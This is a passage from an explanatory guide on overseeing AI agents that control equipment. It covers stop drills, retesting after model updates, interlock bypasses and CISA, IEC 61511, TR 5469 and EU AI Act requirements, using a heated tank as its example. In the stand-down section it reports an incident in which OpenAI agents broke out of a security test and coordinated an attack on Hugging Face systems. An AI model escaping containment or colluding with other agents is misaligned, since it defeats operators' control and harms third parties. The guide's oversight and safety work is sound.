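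It helps to test fixed software separately from the model. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) describes a suite of 135 tests for software that lets a language model operate microscopes. The 120 tests that needed neither a microscope nor a live model passed on every run. Of the 15 that used a live model, between 12 and 15 passed, depending on the run. A single failure in any test of the tank's gate should block the gate's release. The agent will sometimes fail, so its tests have to measure how often.

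### Retesting after a model update

A provider can change a cloud model without notice, and the evidence from 30,000 decisions would then apply only to the old version. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the model version fixed, logging it with every decision and replaying a set of recorded fault scenarios after each update. The software that checks the agent's actions determines whether the new version passes. Comparing the wording of the old and new answers would be a poor test because a model can phrase the same safe command differently.

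*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also calls for rerunning the tests after a change of provider or prompt, or a major update to the documents the model consults. Switching to a backup model can cause an unplanned change of version. Du and colleagues advise that software that switches to a backup when the usual model is unreachable should tell the user or ask for approval. They also recommend versioned releases with a way to return to the previous one. On the tank, the safer course is to use the baseline controller unless the backup model has passed the same tests.

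To compare two versions fairly, testers should give both the same faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) does this by generating its faults from fixed random seeds. But completing 300 scenarios without a failure would support only a claim that the agent fails less than 1 percent of the time. A test of that size can detect that an update has made the agent much worse, but it can't show that the failure rate is still one in 10,000. After a routine update, the agent should therefore return to tighter limits while it builds a new record.

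### Stand-down drills

A stand-down drill tests whether an agent stops when told to, whereas fault injection tests what happens when it stops unexpectedly. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a drill in which the organisation checks that the agent can no longer access any systems and has stopped all activity. The article argues that agents should get no system access until they have passed the drill, and that it must cover agents working as a team.

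Its example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal security test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed this behavior.

A drill on the tank could start while all three agents are busy and one is draining water:

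1. An operator presses the stop button without warning the agents.
2. The PLC cancels every lease, closes the drain valve and puts the baseline controller in charge.
3. The tester sends a command with each agent's old credentials. The PLC must reject all of them.
4. The tester watches the network, the valves and the power meter for ten minutes, long enough for any delayed command to arrive.
5. The tester checks that no agent process has restarted. Software that automatically revives crashed agents could also revive one that an operator has stopped.

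The agents' own reports that they have stopped don't count as evidence. Du and colleagues similarly say that software shouldn't report a job as cancelled until it has confirmation. The stop must also work if the agents never receive the message, so it has to remove their access rather than just ask them to stop.

### When people switch the protection off

Every calculation so far assumes that the protection is switched on. Suppose the trip cuts the heater once a week for no good reason, and each time someone has to walk to the tank to reset the trip while users complain about cold water. After a few months, an operator may put a wire across the relay to keep the heater on, and leave it there because nothing bad happens that day.

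If the trip is bypassed for 5 percent of the year, about 18 days, its PFD rises from 0.01 to about 0.06, and harmful events rise from 0.005 to about 0.03 a year. That increase is far larger than the reduction engineers are likely to get by testing the trip more often.

A bypassed interlock contributed to a fatal explosion at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in West Virginia in 2008. The interlock was meant to prevent workers from adding chemical residue to a treatment vessel before it held enough clean, hot solvent. The US Chemical Safety Board found that someone had deliberately overridden it, and counted this as a principal cause, according to EHS Today's *CSB: Multiple Deficiencies Led to 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion*. The plant was under pressure to resume production and started up before workers had finished the equipment checks. Operators were dealing with several equipment problems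 and didn't fill the vessel with solvent first. The trade magazine ISHN reports that they had also bypassed the interlock in earlier operations, with managers' knowledge.

Neither account cites spurious trips as the cause, so the case is evidence of how a bypass becomes routine when protection interferes with production, whatever the reason. A fallback that interrupts the tank's operation several times a day would create the same pressure to bypass it.

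At the design stage, the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 requires the specification to state the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips, the expected demand rate, the proof-test interval and the rules for bypasses, including how to end them. For the tank, a bypass could require a named person to give a reason and could end automatically after two hours, with the PLC sounding a regular reminder until then. During the bypass, the agent has no control of the heater, and someone stays at the isolating switch. The PLC should log every bypass, because a trip that people keep bypassing probably needs a repair or a better setting.

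## What do standards and regulators require?

No single rulebook covers AI agents that control equipment. Security agencies have published voluntary guidance for this situation. The international safety standards are far more detailed, but their main requirements predate language models. EU law is binding, but several of the most relevant duties take effect only in 2027 and 2028.

### Advice from nine agencies

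The most specific official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with Australia's cyber agency and seven other security bodies in North America, Europe and New Zealand.

The firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants, because they can give plausible but false answers. CISA also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and operators should set thresholds for when to switch. A safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the plant's state should trigger human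 involvement if an AI system rewrites control logic.

| Advice | On the tank | What the designer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Return to conventional automation or manual control | The PLC's own loop holds 60 °C | How long to wait for the agent |
| Set thresholds for leaving AI control | Three excessive commands in an hour end the agent's control | How many errors to allow, and over what period |
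| Add points where a person intervenes | An operator approves the agent's return after a forbidden command | Which events need a person, and what happens until one responds |
| Plan how to bypass or replace the AI | An operator can switch to the PLC's loop by hand | How often to practise |

CISA gives no timeout, heartbeat interval or voting rule. Universal numbers would make little sense, since a 150-second timeout suits the tank but would be useless on a robot arm. But the agencies could have recommended a method, such as working back from the process safety time. Without one, an operator could set a timeout longer than the process safety time and still claim to follow the advice.

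CISA also prefers designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI lasting access to that network. This suits an agent that only gives advice, but an agent that writes setpoints needs inbound access, which should be limited to the command gate.

A disclaimer makes clear that all of this is voluntary and doesn't override existing law.

### Halting an agent

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its access to the network and to the servers that run its model. It also recommends short-lived credentials, a named person responsible for each agent's operation, and controls beyond the safeguards built into the model.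 The NCSC plans to replace this advice with formal guidance.

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily make the equipment safe, because its last order can stay in force until it expires. The stop button should also make the PLC cancel that order and take over, as in the stand-down drill. On the exothermic reactor, cutting the network must not disconnect the controller that runs the cooling.

The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, expects the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to include AI protections, particularly rules on reporting incidents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*.

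### Keeping control and safety apart

IEC 61508 and its process-industry version, IEC 61511, allow a complex or unreliable controller as long as it can't weaken the protection. Under IEC 61511, an ordinary control system that doesn't meet the standard's safety requirements must be kept separate from the safety instrumented system (SIS). Any hardware or software that could stop a safety function from working counts as part of the SIS, even if its main job is something else.

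If the agent's computer can change the tank's trip point, the computer, its operating system, its network software and the language model must all meet the requirements for the safety instrumented system (SIS). They don't have to if the computer can only read the trip's temperature and the connection can't disturb the trip.

IEC 61511 also restricts shared sensors. If one faulty probe could make the control loop overheat the tank and keep the trip from acting, the designer can't use it for both unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. The 2016 edition adds a security risk assessment, which would have to consider what an intruder could do through the agent.

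Under IEC 61508, a designer can't claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless they treat it as a safety system. So even a perfect record doesn't justify leaving out the safety trip when an AI agent adjusts the setpoints.

Neither standard is a law in itself, but regulators and contracts often treat them as the benchmark for good practice.

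### Classifying what the AI does

In 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, on AI and functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reprints it unchanged. According to the report, mature safety standards don't cover AI, and some forbid it. The report gives an example of a scheme that classifies AI by what it does and how well engineers can verify it. The tank examples in the table are illustrations.

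| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A model decides when to trip the heater |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions | A model looks for wear in the trip's relay |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety system that can make automated decisions | A model writes the trip's software |
| B2 | Helps with development, but no automated decision-making is possible | A model suggests tests for the trip |
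| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An agent's setpoints change how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, and segregation and limits prevent any effect on it | An agent reads temperatures but can't send commands |

AI technology falls into one of three classes. Existing safety standards are enough to develop and review Class I technology. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. Deep-learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III. A general-purpose language model probably belongs in Class III, because nobody can specify its behaviour in advance.

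According to the report, there are no known suitable methods for Class III technology at Levels A1 to C. At Level D, designers can use the established approach with any class. Bad commands from the tank's setpoint agent cause demands on the trip, which is the report's example of Level C. Under a strict reading, there is therefore no accepted way to use a language model, even above an unmodified SIS.

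IEC 61511 is more permissive, since it treats a failure of ordinary control as an expected reason for the trip to act. A designer can bring the two closer by giving the agent no credit, which means designing the gate and trip for the highest rate of bad commands the agent could send. The calculated risk then doesn't depend on the agent behaving well, but the gate itself would have to meet IEC 61511's requirements.

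ISO and IEC are developing a more formal successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Its proposed scope includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, which is the tank's arrangement. The comment period for a committee draft of the examples part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change, so it isn't a stable basis for certifying equipment.

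### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act applies its main safety requirements to AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, disregard or override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 15 requires accuracy, cybersecurity and resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this resilience, but doesn't specify timeouts.

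For machines, the main law is the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Several of its requirements bear directly on agents:

- Losing or regaining the network connection must not create a dangerous situation.
- Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command.
- A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct such a machine at all times to keep it safe.

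The first requirement makes a fallback compulsory for any machine that would become dangerous if it lost contact with a remote agent. The manufacturer can use a heartbeat signal, commands that expire or another method, as long as the result is safe.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, requires the European Commission to write requirements equivalent to the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Machinery would otherwise have had to meet the AI Act's requirements directly. The Omnibus also delayed the Act's high-risk duties by 16 months for uses listed in the Act and by 12 months for AI in regulated products.

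| Where the AI is | Rules | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Any new machinery | The Machinery Regulation's existing requirements | 20 January 2027 |
| High-risk AI in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | The AI Act directly, including Articles 14 and 15 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in other regulated products, such as lifts and pressure equipment | The AI Act directly, though the Commission may remove overlapping duties | 2 August 2028 |
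| High-risk AI in machinery | New requirements in the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's | By 2 August 2028 |

*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, explains that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need two assessments for the same AI component, though the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until then, the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements still apply to AI.

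Which EU rules apply depends on the product. Machinery generally has a drive system and moving parts under EU law, so a robot arm clearly qualifies, but a plain tank with an electric heater probably doesn't. If the tank is a pressure vessel, the rules for pressure equipment may apply. If it supplies a district heating network, an agent responsible for its safety could fall under the December 2027 date.

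High-risk AI systems put on the market before the AI Act's duties take effect are generally exempt from them unless their design later changes significantly. Owners will therefore need to know whether replacing an agent's model counts as a significant design change.

### Two designs for the tank

In the first design, the agent writes setpoints but can't change the safety instrumented system (SIS). In the second, the agent decides when to trip the heater, and there is no backup trip.

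| Source | Agent above an untouched SIS | Agent as the trip |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Acceptable with a fallback, but limit control without a human | Advises against it for language models |
| IEC 61511 | Part of ordinary control, separate from the SIS | The agent and everything it relies on must meet the SIS requirements |
| TR 5469 | Level C, or Level D if it can't affect the trip | Level A1, with no known suitable methods for Class III technology |
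| EU law | A safety component only if its failure would endanger people | A safety component |

The second design fails almost every requirement if the agent is a language model. A smaller learned model with one narrow task might be Class II, so additional verification could make it acceptable, though at considerable expense.

The first design's position in EU law is less certain. Under the new test, an AI system that only optimises performance or automates a task isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. If the agent ordered 95 °C, the working trip would cut the heater before anyone got hurt, so the manufacturer can argue that the agent's failure alone endangers nobody. But the test doesn't specify whether to take other protections into account, and the argument fails for hazards that the trip doesn't cover, such as scalding while the mixing valve is out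 for repair.

Under the AI Act, an AI safety component of a regulated product is high-risk only if the product must be assessed by an outside body. The Machinery Regulation requires such an assessment for machine-learning safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", but it is debatable whether that phrase covers a model that stops learning before sale.

The new test could also discourage a useful safeguard. Suppose the setpoint agent is also allowed to switch the heater off, but never on, while the hard-wired trip stays in place. TR 5469 puts such additional protection in Level C if its failure isn't critical to acceptable risk. In EU law, however, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The ability to switch the heater off could therefore turn the agent from an optimiser into a safety component,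 even though it makes the tank safer. Fixed software that monitors for the same danger would avoid the problem, provided it doesn't count as AI.

### Should the agent advise or act?

Engineers disagree about how much an agent should do on its own above the safety system. In *The Overlooked Industrial AI Race*, Foster (2026) argues that AI in a plant "should be in the loop, not in charge". In most cases, he wants it to propose improvements, flag anomalies and predict faults, while tested deterministic systems keep control of the limits and interlocks. He warns that a model's behaviour can drift, that one bad output can spread through connected equipment, and that engineers often can't trace why a model acted as it did. CISA also advises limiting control without a human.

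One argument for letting the AI act, rather than only advise, comes from Google's data centres. When Google gave its AI direct control of cooling in 2018, Gamble and Gao explained that carrying out its recommendations had taken operators too much effort and supervision. The tank would have the same problem. If an operator spent 20 seconds checking each of 1,440 recommendations a day, the checking alone would take eight hours, and few people would stay attentive for long.

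The two sides agree that the AI should work within limits, but they dispute whether a person should approve ordinary actions inside those limits. Foster calls for permitted ranges, rate limits and safe states that the AI can't override, and he keeps human confirmation for high-stakes decisions. Google's system worked within limits that the local controls checked.

Whether to require approval of the agent's setpoints should depend on which hazards the fixed protections cover. Approving every setpoint between 60 and 72 °C adds little protection against overheating, because the gate and trip already guard against it. Approval is more useful against hazards with no automatic protection, such as scalding. If the agent chooses one setpoint an hour, checking all 24 takes only eight minutes a day, so a plant could start by requiring approval for every setpoint and require it less often as the agent's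 operating record grows.

CISA advises operators to first consider whether an established technology would meet their needs. For example, a PLC can already hold a tank at a fixed temperature, so an agent is worth adding only if its choice of setpoints saves enough energy to pay for the extra protection and testing.
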